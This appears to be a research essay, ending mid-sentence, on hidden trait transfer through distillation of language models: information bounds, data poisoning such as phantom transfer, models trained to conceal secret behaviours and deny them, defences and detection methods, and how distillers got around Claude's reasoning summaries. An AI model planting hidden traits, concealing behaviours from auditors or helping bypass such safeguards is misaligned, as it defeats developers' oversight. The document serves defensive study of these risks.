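There is a simple limit on how much a student trained on sampled tokens can learn about a secret. The mutual information I(S; X) between the secret S and the teacher's text X measures how much, on average, reading X reduces an outsider's uncertainty about S. It is given here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Let P_s be the distribution of texts from a teacher that knows the secret s, and P̄ the average of these distributions over all possible secrets. Let Q be the distribution of texts from a reference model that never saw the secret. Then

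I(S; X) = E_s[KL(P_s ‖ P̄)] = E_s[KL(P_s ‖ Q)] − KL(P̄ ‖ Q)

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative, and dropping it leaves an upper bound. A language model writes one token at a time, which lets the bound split into a sum over positions:

I(S; X) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(P_s(next token | text so far) ‖ Q(next token | text so far))]

So the data can carry at most as much information about the secret as the expected divergence between the teacher and the reference model, summed over all the tokens. Training a student on the data can't add any. Jagielski and colleagues similarly note that privacy attacks can be no more powerful against a student than against its teacher.

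As an example with invented figures, suppose that knowing the secret changes the teacher's predictions by 0.001 nats per number, and the student trains on 100,000 numbers. The bound is then 100 nats, or about 144 bits.

The 144-bit bound is more than enough for a short hyperparameter setting. A learning rate with two significant digits and one of five possible exponents has 450 possible values, or about 9 bits, so 144 bits could in principle hold 16 such settings. A page of code with 2,000 characters takes 16,000 bits as plain text. Even compressed to one bit per character, it would need 2,000 bits, about 14 times the bound. If all 2,000-bit possibilities are equally likely, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the chance of reconstructing the whole page correctly to about 7%.

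The idea behind the code could contain much less information than the code itself. If an expert could list 1,000 tricks that a laboratory might be using, identifying the right one would take only about 10 bits.

The bound also grows with the amount of data. At the same rate, half a million lists of ten numbers (5 million numbers) allow about 7,200 bits, more than the page of code needs. A small effect on each number therefore doesn't show that a large dataset is safe.

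But the bound can be far too high. Suppose the secret is only which of 16 animals the teacher prefers, and the preference changes the teacher's predictions by 0.1 nats per number (again an invented figure). The bound for 100,000 numbers would be about 14,000 bits, but the data can't contain more than 4 bits about the secret. The numbers repeat the same signal, and the bound includes each repetition as if it were new information.

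A laboratory could estimate the bound for its own data by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the reference model give to each output. Dubiński and colleagues made the same comparison when they selected the lists most characteristic of their teacher. A reference model trained the same way but with a different secret would give a much tighter bound than the original base model, because fine-tuning also changes a model's style.

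One of the two conditions for the bound is that the student sees sampled tokens rather than soft labels, which give the teacher's probabilities directly. If a developer stores 32 probabilities at 16 bits each, one soft label can hold up to 512 bits, although most of them would contain nothing about the secret. This is why a few thousand soft labels can be enough for identification.

The choice of requests and the filtering must not depend on the secret either. A filter that applies a fixed rule can only remove information, but a filter that uses the secret, or uses the teacher that knows it, can add some. Long and Paulo put a preference for elephants into random numbers in a similar way, by choosing which numbers to mask.

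### What the data contain and what training recovers

A low bound rules out a leak, but a student may not learn the secret even when the bound is high. For example, a model trained on a file that contains an encrypted copy of an unpublished method would learn nothing useful about the method. In Chauhan and Shah's digit network, too, a student could fail to use information that the teacher's outputs still contained.

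Someone with a list of possible secrets could extract more from the same data than a student model does, because ordinary training doesn't search through candidates. They could train one model on each possible secret and check which model gives the data the highest probability. A total divergence of 100 nats would usually be overwhelming evidence for the right candidate over a model without the secret.

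No one appears to have published a test of whether a specific fact, such as a password or a hyperparameter, can pass to a student through filtered text about something else. The closest experiment is informal, and its result was negative. A researcher put eight long random passwords into the system prompt of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researcher then trained students without the prompt to match these models' probabilities on ordinary instructions and answers. After training, the students gave the passwords no more probability than random strings they had never trained on. The log-probability stayed around −100 nats, lower than the score of about −85 for a model that knew the format and guessed every character.

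The passwords may have been too long, so the researcher also tried very short ones. Telling the teacher that it liked something had a far stronger effect on the student than telling it that the same word was a password. This may be because a liking for owls affects many of the teacher's answers, while a password matters only when someone asks for it. A student that imitates the teacher's answers to other questions would then learn almost nothing about the password.

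This is weak evidence about research secrets. The passwords were in a prompt, whereas a research model would hold its secrets in its weights. Unlike a password, a confidential method could also change how a model writes code. The researcher hadn't filtered the training text, so some of the preferences may have been transmitted through ordinary distillation.

A better test could use canaries, which *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes as synthetic records containing secrets that an auditor plants in training data and later tries to extract. Researchers could train a teacher on some random strings and hold back others from the same generator. The teacher would then write text on unrelated subjects, and a student would train on the text that passed a filter. If the student gave the planted strings a higher average probability than the held-back ones, the text would have carried some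 information about the planted strings. With thousands of strings, even a tiny average difference would be detectable.

The test would probably need millions of samples for a negative result to mean much for a large laboratory. Dubiński and colleagues' rule about answering in French also needed millions.

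## Filtering, detection and prevention

Researchers have tested most defences against hidden trait transfer on preferences for a favourite animal, and apparently none on a memorised fact hidden in unrelated text. Several defences work well on preferences. A developer can clean the training data, change how the student model trains, check the student for traits after training, or choose a student that is less likely to pick them up. Some of these methods only work if the developer knows which trait to look for, so they don't help with traits nobody has noticed.

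### Filters and paraphrases

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured how much of a preference survives a fairly strict filter. They prompted a Qwen model to love owls, wolves or elephants, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on its answers to everyday requests and olympiad maths problems. Before training, they dropped every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, and every answer that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. The student still named the animal 34% of the time. The two models have different base models, so the everyday answers probably still contained faint traces of meaning. (The maths answers alone did not pass on much of a preference.)

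A filter can miss traces of a trait even when it is designed to look for that trait. Feng and colleagues describe a data-poisoning method called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference for a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism answers ordinary instructions. A judge model was given the target and told to flag even subtle signs of it, but the preference still reached the student. People and other language models could later often identify the target by reading the data, so better filters might catch more. When the developer knows which prompts matter, replacing the teacher's answers to those prompts has worked better than deleting them.

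Paraphrasing the data doesn't require knowing the trait. Prasanna and colleagues had the student model, which had no special liking for the animal, rewrite different parts of the filtered data before training.

| What the student model rewrote | Student names the animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| The requests only | 22% | 78% |
| The answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
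| The answers, each in one pass | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting the answers removes more of the preference because it replaces the teacher's wording, but it also removes some of the reasoning that makes the answers useful. Much of the damage in the last row came from the student model shortening long solutions, so a better rewriter might do less harm. The rewriter also has to be free of the trait, since teachers have passed on preferences through their own paraphrases.

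Rewriting only the requests takes almost no effort, but it does not reliably prevent transfer. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the instructions around maths problems and still saw transfer in many cases.

The effective measure that needed the fewest resources in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments was to use less data and repeat it. Training 16 times on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, cut the preference from 34% to 2% without reducing maths accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that a larger set of distinct number lists strengthens transfer. The researchers don't know whether repetition would work for more complex traits. It could also increase the risk of leaking secrets, because a student trained on the same text 16 times is more likely to memorise any confidential detail the filter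 missed. Replacing up to a fifth of the teacher's answers with the student model's own was less useful because it reduced the maths gains along with the preference.

Masking divergence tokens is more selective. It largely stopped transfer through number lists in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, but in Tang and Yen's work on ordinary answers, it left between 40% and 71% of the gap between students of the two teachers. The tokens make up a small share of the text, so masking them should lose little training data. However, developers find them by comparing teachers with different traits, so they need to know what kind of trait to vary.

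### Changing how the student trains

Inoculation prompting also depends on naming the trait. The developer trains the student with a system prompt such as "You love owls", then removes the prompt afterwards. Because the prompt already makes owl-influenced answers more probable, training puts less pressure on the student's default behaviour to change. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, this barely affected the maths gains, and it reduced the animal preference more when the prompt identified the animal more precisely.

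Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, needs no such description. It adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

loss = −log p_student(the teacher's token) + λ · KL(p_base ‖ p_student)

The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero. While λ is 1, the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the average of the teacher's and the base model's. If the base model gives a token 10% and the teacher gives it 14%, the student is trained toward 12%, though the exact figure differs because the penalty uses flattened distributions. The penalty therefore weakens the small differences that carry the trait, and nobody has to identify them first.

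Liminal training was tested on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After ordinary training on number lists, the probability of the teacher's favourite animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points after liminal training. When the training data were maths solutions, the increases were 3.3 points with ordinary training and 0.85 with liminal training. Students kept nearly all of their improvement in maths (22.2 points instead of 23.0), although Llama 3 8B lost more of it, gaining 27.5 points instead of 34.8. Liminal training also requires running the base model at every training step.

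These probabilities are averages over the whole of training, so they could understate a preference that grew late, after the penalty had faded.

The timing of the penalty matters a lot. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen student model on maths solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French, then asked the student questions in English.

| Penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
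|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The French was plainly visible, so this experiment did not test hidden transfer. It does show that an early penalty can separate a habit from a skill much more efficiently than a constant one, though Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why. They tried to test the method on misalignment too, but could not get misalignment to pass reliably between their models. They also tried freezing the early layers, which reduced transfer only partly, and the student got worse at maths as they froze more layers.

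Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, did test a defence against misalignment. Before training, they measure how a biased system prompt changes the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. This gives a direction for the trait. During training, they track how far the student has drifted along it (δ) and add a penalty only when it leaves an allowed band:

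penalty = λ [max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

This cut the share of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% when the number lists came from a misaligned Qwen teacher. Owl preferences fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, and whale preferences from 48.1% to 0.3%. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed for Qwen but fell by about four points for Llama in the animal experiments. An ordinary Kullback–Leibler penalty strong enough to suppress Qwen's malicious answers equally well lowered its accuracy by about 12 points.

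The method needs a description of the trait and measures drift along only one direction. In a separate experiment with Gemma, the student's preference for tigers rose slightly while the measured drift fell, so the probe can sometimes miss a change in a student.

### Safeguards that strengthen transfer

Both penalties are forms of regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data. Feng and colleagues found that several other forms instead make transfer stronger. Shrinking the trained weights toward zero gave high-rank students a strong preference for cats, which they had otherwise barely acquired. The same kind of penalty strengthened phantom transfer in students trained with high-rank LoRA, but had little effect when all the weights were trained.

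They also tested preference data chosen by logit-linear selection. The usual training method for such data has a setting, β, that keeps the student close to its starting model. The student barely acquired the hidden preference at β = 0.02. It acquired the preference at 0.04, and raising β to 0.16 strengthened it at every LoRA rank they tried and under full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the weights, like a low rank or a large dataset, discourages memorising separate examples more than it discourages adopting the teacher's general tendency, which carries the trait.

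This doesn't contradict the results for liminal training, which penalises changes in the student's predictions on the teacher's text, where the trait's influence lies. But β also limits changes in predictions, so the difference between weights and predictions can't be the whole explanation. The early timing or the learning rate, which Feng and colleagues chose to maximise transfer, may also matter. Nobody seems to have tested liminal training on hundreds of thousands of lists, where transfer is strongest. Developers should therefore test a penalty under their intended training settings before relying on it.

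### Finding a trait that nobody has named

A developer can look for a trait before training a student at all. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a method called SALVE, which keeps the model fixed and searches for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. If a prompted teacher wrote the data, the expected loss under a candidate prompt s is

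constant + KL(p_teacher ‖ p_model with prompt s)

The divergence is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so in theory no other prompt fits the data better. Testing every possible prompt is impractical, so SALVE trains a block of 128 vectors to take the place of a prompt, then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. SALVE builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

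SALVE recovered prompts from number lists written by teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of 20 prompts named the animal. An earlier method of the same type named it in 7 of 20, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also identified the animal from data that had barely affected Llama students. The same kind of data did transmit the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to those students' system prompt, so a dataset that leaves one student unchanged may still affect another.

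SALVE has also worked for traits more serious than a favourite animal. Researchers used logit-linear selection to choose preference data that made models more flattering or more malicious. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that usually let an automated auditor guess the trait. One such prompt began by asking the reader to imagine being a malevolent AI. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen data almost never led the auditor to the trait.

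The method was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. It would probably work poorly for skills too, since none of the prompts Dubiński and colleagues tried could reproduce them.

Other methods compare the trained student with the original model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures how fine-tuning changes the activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Researchers translate the average change into words, or amplify it, add it back to the model and read the output. For a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the words included "cat" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote one about a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given this information identified the preference and received full marks.

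Only that student, of the 33 models in the study, had learned its trait subliminally. The others had trained directly on text about their subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Across all the models, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at finding specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, so the method may work less well on models trained on varied data.

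The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reads the changed weights directly. For each word w, researchers find the direction τ that represents it in the original model, then calculate how much of the student's weight updates, ΔW, lies along that direction:

score(w) = Σ ‖τᵀ ΔW‖²

They tested 30 students with preferences for animals or colours and ranked 12,688 English words for each. The correct word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. The mistakes were close in meaning, such as "kitten" for "cat" and "turquoise" for "teal". When they asked the students about their favourites and compared the probabilities of 30 possible answers, the right one came first for at most 17 students. With a few neutral students for comparison, the lens also separated students with a hidden preference from those without one almost perfectly.

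This is the best detection rate so far for simple preferences, but the lens has not been tried on facts or on dispositions such as misalignment. It can find only what is on its list of candidates. An unpublished method might not have a name to put on that list, and a secret learning rate would be one of many numbers the list would have to include.

### Removing a trait from the weights

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses several students to find a trait without a list of candidates. One teacher writes datasets for different tasks, such as summarising news and continuing lists of names, and each student, a copy of the same model, trains on one dataset. The students should learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should affect them all about equally, so the method looks for the direction of change that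 is most consistent across them.

For example, suppose three copies change by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the trait's direction, and by 10, 2 and 6 along a skill's direction (invented figures). The average change is mostly skill, at 6 to 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait. The full method does this for all directions together:

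u = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change and S describes how the changes vary between tasks.

Egan and colleagues used nine tasks to find the direction linked to the animal preference, then removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. In every task shown, some amount of removal eliminated the preference without hurting performance. Pushing the student far along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which lets a developer identify the trait.

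They tested only one Qwen model, one low LoRA rank and animal preferences. They argue that a trait that passes unevenly between tasks is less of a threat because students won't acquire it reliably. This argument is less reassuring for a backdoor, which matters only when its trigger appears, or for a confidential coding method, which might affect a student trained on code but not one trained on news. The method could misclassify such knowledge as an ordinary skill and leave it in place.

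### Questioning a student instead of its teacher

Hidden transfer can help expose a trait. Prasanna and colleagues took 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to have a secret behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. They used each version as a teacher, training a student from the ordinary Llama model on the teacher's soft labels for everyday requests. Under the most direct questioning, about 22% of the teachers' answers revealed the behaviour, compared with 65% of the students' answers. (The student figure uses the point in training at which each student revealed the most.) An auditor who read three answers without knowing what to look for identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of cases for students and 38% for teachers.

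Removing all the answers that showed the behaviour made no significant difference in a version of the test that used sampled tokens. Students had apparently learned about the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. One student could describe a habit of becoming increasingly cheerful over a long conversation, although its training data consisted of single answers.

This is more complex than a preference, and closer to what an auditor would want to find in a research model. But it failed for most of the 14 behaviours when the researchers used a different method to train the teachers to conceal them. Students of these teachers averaged only 7%, possibly because the teachers themselves no longer represented the behaviour clearly.

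### Different and freshly initialised students

Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's is a strong defence against trait transmission through number lists. Liu and colleagues tested every teacher-student pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, using the quarter of the lists that the student's base model rated most characteristic of the trait. When Qwen was both teacher and student, 45.2% of the student's answers were malicious. When the teacher and student had different base models, the rate never exceeded 0.9%.

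The protection is weaker for ordinary text. In Prasanna and colleagues' work, the 34% animal preference passed from Qwen to Llama. The secret behaviours depended much more on the base model. Admissions fell from 65% to 18% when the student was Llama 3.1 8B. However, a student built from Llama 3.1 70B, which shares the teacher's pretrained base but had different later training, still reached 63%, so choosing another version from the same family is not enough.

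The most thorough option is to train a network from random weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* as a way to make unlearning last. Unlearning means training a model to stop showing some knowledge or ability, and a little further training can usually bring it back. The researchers taught a small language model English and Korean, suppressed the Korean, and trained a new network of the same design on the suppressed model's soft labels. In a second experiment, they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

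The new networks learned the abilities the researchers wanted to keep, but mostly did not learn the suppressed ones. When the researchers retrained the new networks on Korean or on multiplication and division, they relearned much more slowly than the suppressed originals, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the removed material. Matching outputs was not enough by itself. An original model trained to imitate one that had never learned Korean still recovered the language quickly, because its old weights retained much of the ability.

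Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

They then repaired the damaged network by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α removes more of the old ability but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% as much compute. That is still far more compute than a laboratory would normally use for fine-tuning. The method required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

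The developer also has to know what to suppress and have examples of it. Korean and multiplication are broad abilities, and the main tests used small models, so the results don't establish that a short memorised fact would also fail to transfer. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, student models recovered some of their teachers' memorised labels without sharing the teachers' starting weights. If a teacher's soft labels still reflect a secret, a fresh network could learn it from them.

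## Whether a research model could pass its secrets to other models

No published experiment has tested whether a confidential training method can pass from one model to another through unrelated outputs. Any answer therefore has to combine results about animals, backdoors and random functions, which cover some parts of the question much better than others.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes model A on one team's unpublished training recipe, which has three invented parts: an idea (limit certain internal values during training), a setting (a limit of ±7.5) and a finding (the limit helps if introduced late in training but does harm if present from the start). Model A then writes website code, software tests and answers to everyday questions, and a filter removes everything about training neural networks. The laboratory fine-tunes model B, which has the same base model, on what remains.

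The recipe can leak through B only if A's unrelated outputs differ because of it and B trains on enough of them. B must then learn the recipe itself, not just a vague inclination toward it, and someone must extract it from B.

### What the recipe changes in A's other outputs

Fine-tuning on the recipe would almost certainly change A's unrelated outputs a little, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on an arbitrary function, and its word lists and everyday answers let a student recover part of the function.

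But most of the change in A might have nothing to do with the recipe's details, because training on any collection of machine-learning documents would shift A's style and interests. A second model, A′, trained on the same documents with 7.5 replaced by 8, would isolate the effect of the setting. B can learn which number the team uses only from differences between the outputs of A and A′. Nobody has measured such a difference. It is probably tiny, because the number matters mainly when A writes about the limit, and the filter removes that text.

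By the information bound, identifying a setting among 450 equally likely values takes about 6.1 nats. If, for illustration, changing the setting altered A's predictions by a billionth of a nat per token, even a perfect reader would need about 6 billion tokens to identify it. The idea of limiting internal values could have a much larger effect on A's predictions, because it might change how A writes all kinds of numerical code.

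The theory is stronger for a recipe in A's system prompt than for one in its weights. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, two different prompts almost always give a model different output probabilities, so with unlimited data only the true prompt would fit perfectly. But the proof treats the weights as exact real numbers, and datasets in practice are finite and filtered. The difference between two prompts can also be too small to use. In the informal test with random passwords in a prompt, the students did not pick up the passwords at all.

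### How much of A's output B trains on

Inside a laboratory, B could easily train on a lot of A's output, and the laboratory can also use A's soft labels because it owns A.

Whether a research model's secrets pass to other models could depend on whether those models train on its soft labels. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the random function passed only through soft labels, and the rule about answering in French took far more data to pass on without them.

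More data also strengthens the signal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, student models trained on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal or colour came to represent unrelated pictures as closer to that trait. The shift was nearly seven times as large with 100,000 lists as with 10,000.

However, A's outputs would normally be only part of B's training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes students trained on 10,000 number lists, some from an animal-loving teacher and the rest random or from a neutral model. The students' preference for the animal weakened as the share of these other lists grew. Dubiński and colleagues think real training sets could strengthen transfer because they are larger, more varied and may contain text related to the trait, but they have not tested this. It is unclear which effect would be larger for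 B.

### Whether B learns the recipe or only leans toward it

The evidence for a leak is weakest here. Student models often acquire a trait that is only similar to the teacher's, such as red instead of vermilion, and students that inherited a habit of refusing never reproduced their teacher's exact sentence.

Students can also pick up the subject of a trait without the teacher's view of it. This happened in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* with three students of a cat-hating teacher. Even when asked which animal they hated, two of them almost never named a cat, while the third did in 60% of its answers. By analogy, B might bring up limits on internal values more often without learning that these limits do harm early in training. A competitor would then miss one of the most valuable parts of the recipe, because much of what a research team knows is which promising ideas fail.

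Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with a random function is the best evidence that a model can pass on more than a tendency, although the student learned only a rough version of the function. The teacher had also been trained on 50,000 examples of one consistent pattern, whereas the limit of ±7.5 is a single number that the team's documents might mention a few dozen times.

The most plausible leak is therefore a stronger tendency toward methods the base model already knows. Dubiński and colleagues suggest, based on their letter-counting result, that subliminal learning may amplify behaviour that is already present. Limiting internal values is a published technique, so B might suggest it more readily. That could still save a competitor time by indicating which of many published techniques to try first.

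### Getting the recipe out of B

If B had learned the recipe well, extracting it might not be hard. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. They trained one version of Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which an assistant gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never used it, so the model had to infer the word. Another version learned the user's gender from 500 answers that assumed it.

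The two most effective ways to extract these secrets needed no access to the models' internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's next message, reasoning that its training in secrecy applied mainly to the assistant's replies. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less.

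B would be a much harder case for an auditor. Cywiński and colleagues' models used their secrets about as well as models that had them in the prompt, and the researchers told their auditor what kind of secret to look for. B would probably hold only a faint trace of the secret. If hidden transfer made the true setting ten times as probable in B's answers, from 1 in 450 to 1 in 45, B would still be wrong about 98% of the time, and its wrong answers would look as plausible as the right one. Comparing B with a control student would show which answer had become more probable, but an outsider is unlikely to have a control student.

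Someone who has the base model and A's outputs might not need B. SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, needs only those two things, but it relies on running the base model and adjusting its inputs directly. When the researchers instead showed examples from the data to GPT-5.4-mini, with scores for its earlier guesses, GPT-5.4-mini never named the teacher's favourite animal in 20 runs. One of its guesses for the cat data began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver."

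SALVE recovers only the gist of a prompt, though, and can add details that were never there. One prompt it recovered from data selected for flattery included the words "I'm very judgmental about carbs." An invented limit of ±6 would look just as convincing as the real one. SALVE's weaker results with steered teachers also suggest that it may struggle to recover a recipe that A learned through training.

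### Siblings, successors and agents that read A's output

A and B come from the same base model, so B is the most exposed of the likely recipients. The table compares B with three others. The table's last column is partly extrapolation, because nobody has tested any of them with a recipe.

| Recipient | Same base as A? | A's soft labels available? | What might pass through unrelated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
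| Sibling, such as B | Yes | Yes | A leaning toward the idea, perhaps some skill in using it |
| Successor with new pretraining | No | Yes | Mainly habits that ordinary prose can carry |
| Outside company's model | No | Usually not | Broad habits and general reasoning skill |
| Agent that only reads A's output | Makes little difference | No | Almost nothing |

A newly pretrained successor would not share A's starting weights, the condition under which hidden transfer is most reliable, even if the laboratory closely repeated the old procedure. Soft labels are still a concern because the students that Behrens and Zdeborová trained recovered some memorised labels without sharing their teachers' starting weights. However, those students' training questions closely resembled the ones left out. A successor trained on A's probabilities for other questions about training methods would therefore be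 at more risk of learning A's secrets than one trained on website code.

An agent that only reads A's code doesn't change its own weights, so it can't learn through thousands of small training steps. Models shown number lists have done no better than chance at identifying the trait behind them. But the agent could still pass the text on. If it stores A's answers and a developer later trains a model on them, that model is in the same position as any other student.

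Broad tendencies such as flattery can pass from one base model to a different one when someone selects the training data for that purpose, as in logit-linear selection. That person has to know the trait, so this method is more relevant to a deliberate leak by an insider than to an accidental one.

### Outside companies that distil laboratory models

Outside companies already train on the outputs of laboratories' models on a very large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting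 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

According to Anthropic, the companies wanted skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic's interface returns a coded reference instead of the original. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by opening a new session and having Claude turn the reference back into text. Anthropic's accounts of these campaigns describe companies collecting answers and reasoning, but not token probabilities.

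An outside company therefore usually has only sampled text and a different base model, and the evidence for hidden transfer is weakest for that combination. A huge number of exchanges may not make up for this. Alibaba's reported total of exchanges is over 33 times the 4.5 million lists that Dubiński and colleagues used to pass on a rule about French, but the student model in that study shared its teacher's base model.

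An outsider is also unlikely to reach A directly, because all the campaigns that Anthropic found targeted models open to the public. The recipe would have to pass from A to a public model such as B, then from B to the outsider's model. Students usually acquire a weaker version of their teacher's trait, so the second step would probably weaken the signal further.

Anthropic reports one effect that resembles hidden transfer. In its research, distilling a frontier model helped another model gain dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student acquiring general reasoning ability, which improves its performance on nearly every task. A student that reasons better can make more use of its existing knowledge and might even reinvent the idea in the recipe, but better reasoning would not reveal that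 the team had settled on 7.5. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not pass to the distilled models, so even a tendency that affects many of a teacher's answers may not survive distillation.

The US agencies advise laboratories that suspect distillation to subtly change their models' answers so that the data is less useful for training. Such changes might also disturb a hidden signal, but nobody appears to have tested this. According to the advisory, the companies doing the distillation already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

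### When the recipe is in plain sight

Hidden transmission needs a lot of data and a suitable student model, while plain disclosure needs only one line. If A writes "limit = 7.5" in a configuration file, any person who reads the file learns the exact setting, and so can any model, whatever its base model.

A would have many chances to do this. An engineer on another team might ask why a training run keeps failing, and A might suggest the limit. It might also put 7.5 into someone else's code as a sensible default, with nothing to show that the number is confidential.

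Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude for distillation and also for its own AI research, including work on model architectures and training environments. Anthropic does not report that Claude revealed a confidential method. But if a public model had learned one, ordinary questions about this kind of work could lead it to reveal the method.

A's written reasoning is another risk, because A could work through the recipe there before giving a harmless final answer. A filter that checks only final answers would miss it. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

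Some text can also reflect the recipe without stating it. Cywiński and colleagues' model learned "gold" from hints that never contained the word. Similarly, B might infer the team's finding if A's numerical code always introduces limits late. A filter for 7.5 or the method's name would miss this pattern, although an expert who read enough of the code might notice it. A student with a different base model could learn it too, because any capable model can pick up the pattern's meaning.

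A laboratory that wants to protect a recipe should therefore first check what A writes openly about it, including in its reasoning and in code for other teams. Open disclosure can reach every recipient in the table and reveal exact details, which nobody has shown the hidden route can do.

### Arguments for and against relying on separation

One reason not to assume that a secret will stay inside A is that the signal is hard to detect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* warns that standard checks of the training data would not catch it.

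Finding no leak in one student model is also weak evidence that the next won't learn the secret. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Llama students barely picked up an animal preference under the usual training method, but did pick it up when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a vector. The researchers conclude that the data reliably contain the information and that the student's training determines whether the student learns it. If they are right, a laboratory that finds no leak with one training method can't assume that another method will be safe.

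The case for separation is that the channel is too unreliable to carry anything precise. Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or the LoRA rank could make a preference disappear, and a preference is far simpler than a recipe. Some of Dubiński and colleagues' own results support this view. The rule about French almost disappeared when they applied LoRA at the same rank to every layer. They call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in real products.

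Both arguments have some merit in the hypothetical case, since a competitor could not count on getting the recipe through B, but the laboratory could not be sure that none of it had passed. None of this evidence comes from a trade secret, so the disagreement is mostly about how far results on simpler traits apply. Until someone tests whether a recipe can pass between models this way, a sensible precaution would be to avoid training public models on A's soft labels if they share A's base model. This would block the hidden route with the strongest evidence. The laboratory could still use A's filtered text, though some risk would remain.

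### An experiment with invented recipes

A simple first test could use the models that Cywiński and colleagues have released. They trained versions of Gemma to keep the words "gold", "moon" and "flag" secret. Researchers could ask each version the same everyday questions, filter hints out of the answers, and train a fresh copy of Gemma on each set. If the copy trained on the "gold" model's answers gave "gold" a higher probability than the other two copies did, a specific word would have passed between models. However, the secret word shapes much of what these models learned to do, so it may pass more easily than one setting among many.

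A more decisive test would train a pair of teachers on invented recipes. Researchers would write 3,000 recipes, each in two versions. The versions would differ only in the setting for 1,000 recipes, only in the idea for another 1,000, and only in the finding for the rest. A coin toss would decide which version of each recipe went to teacher A, and teacher A′ would get the other. The researchers would also add about ten times as much unrelated text, as Cywiński and colleagues did, because a small, narrow training set can leave unnaturally strong traces.

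Both teachers would then respond to the same unrelated requests. If a filter removed either teacher's response, the researchers would drop that request for both. Student B would train on A's responses and student B′ on those of A′, in the same order and with the same training settings. For each recipe, let v be the version that A learned and u the version that A′ learned. The researchers would calculate

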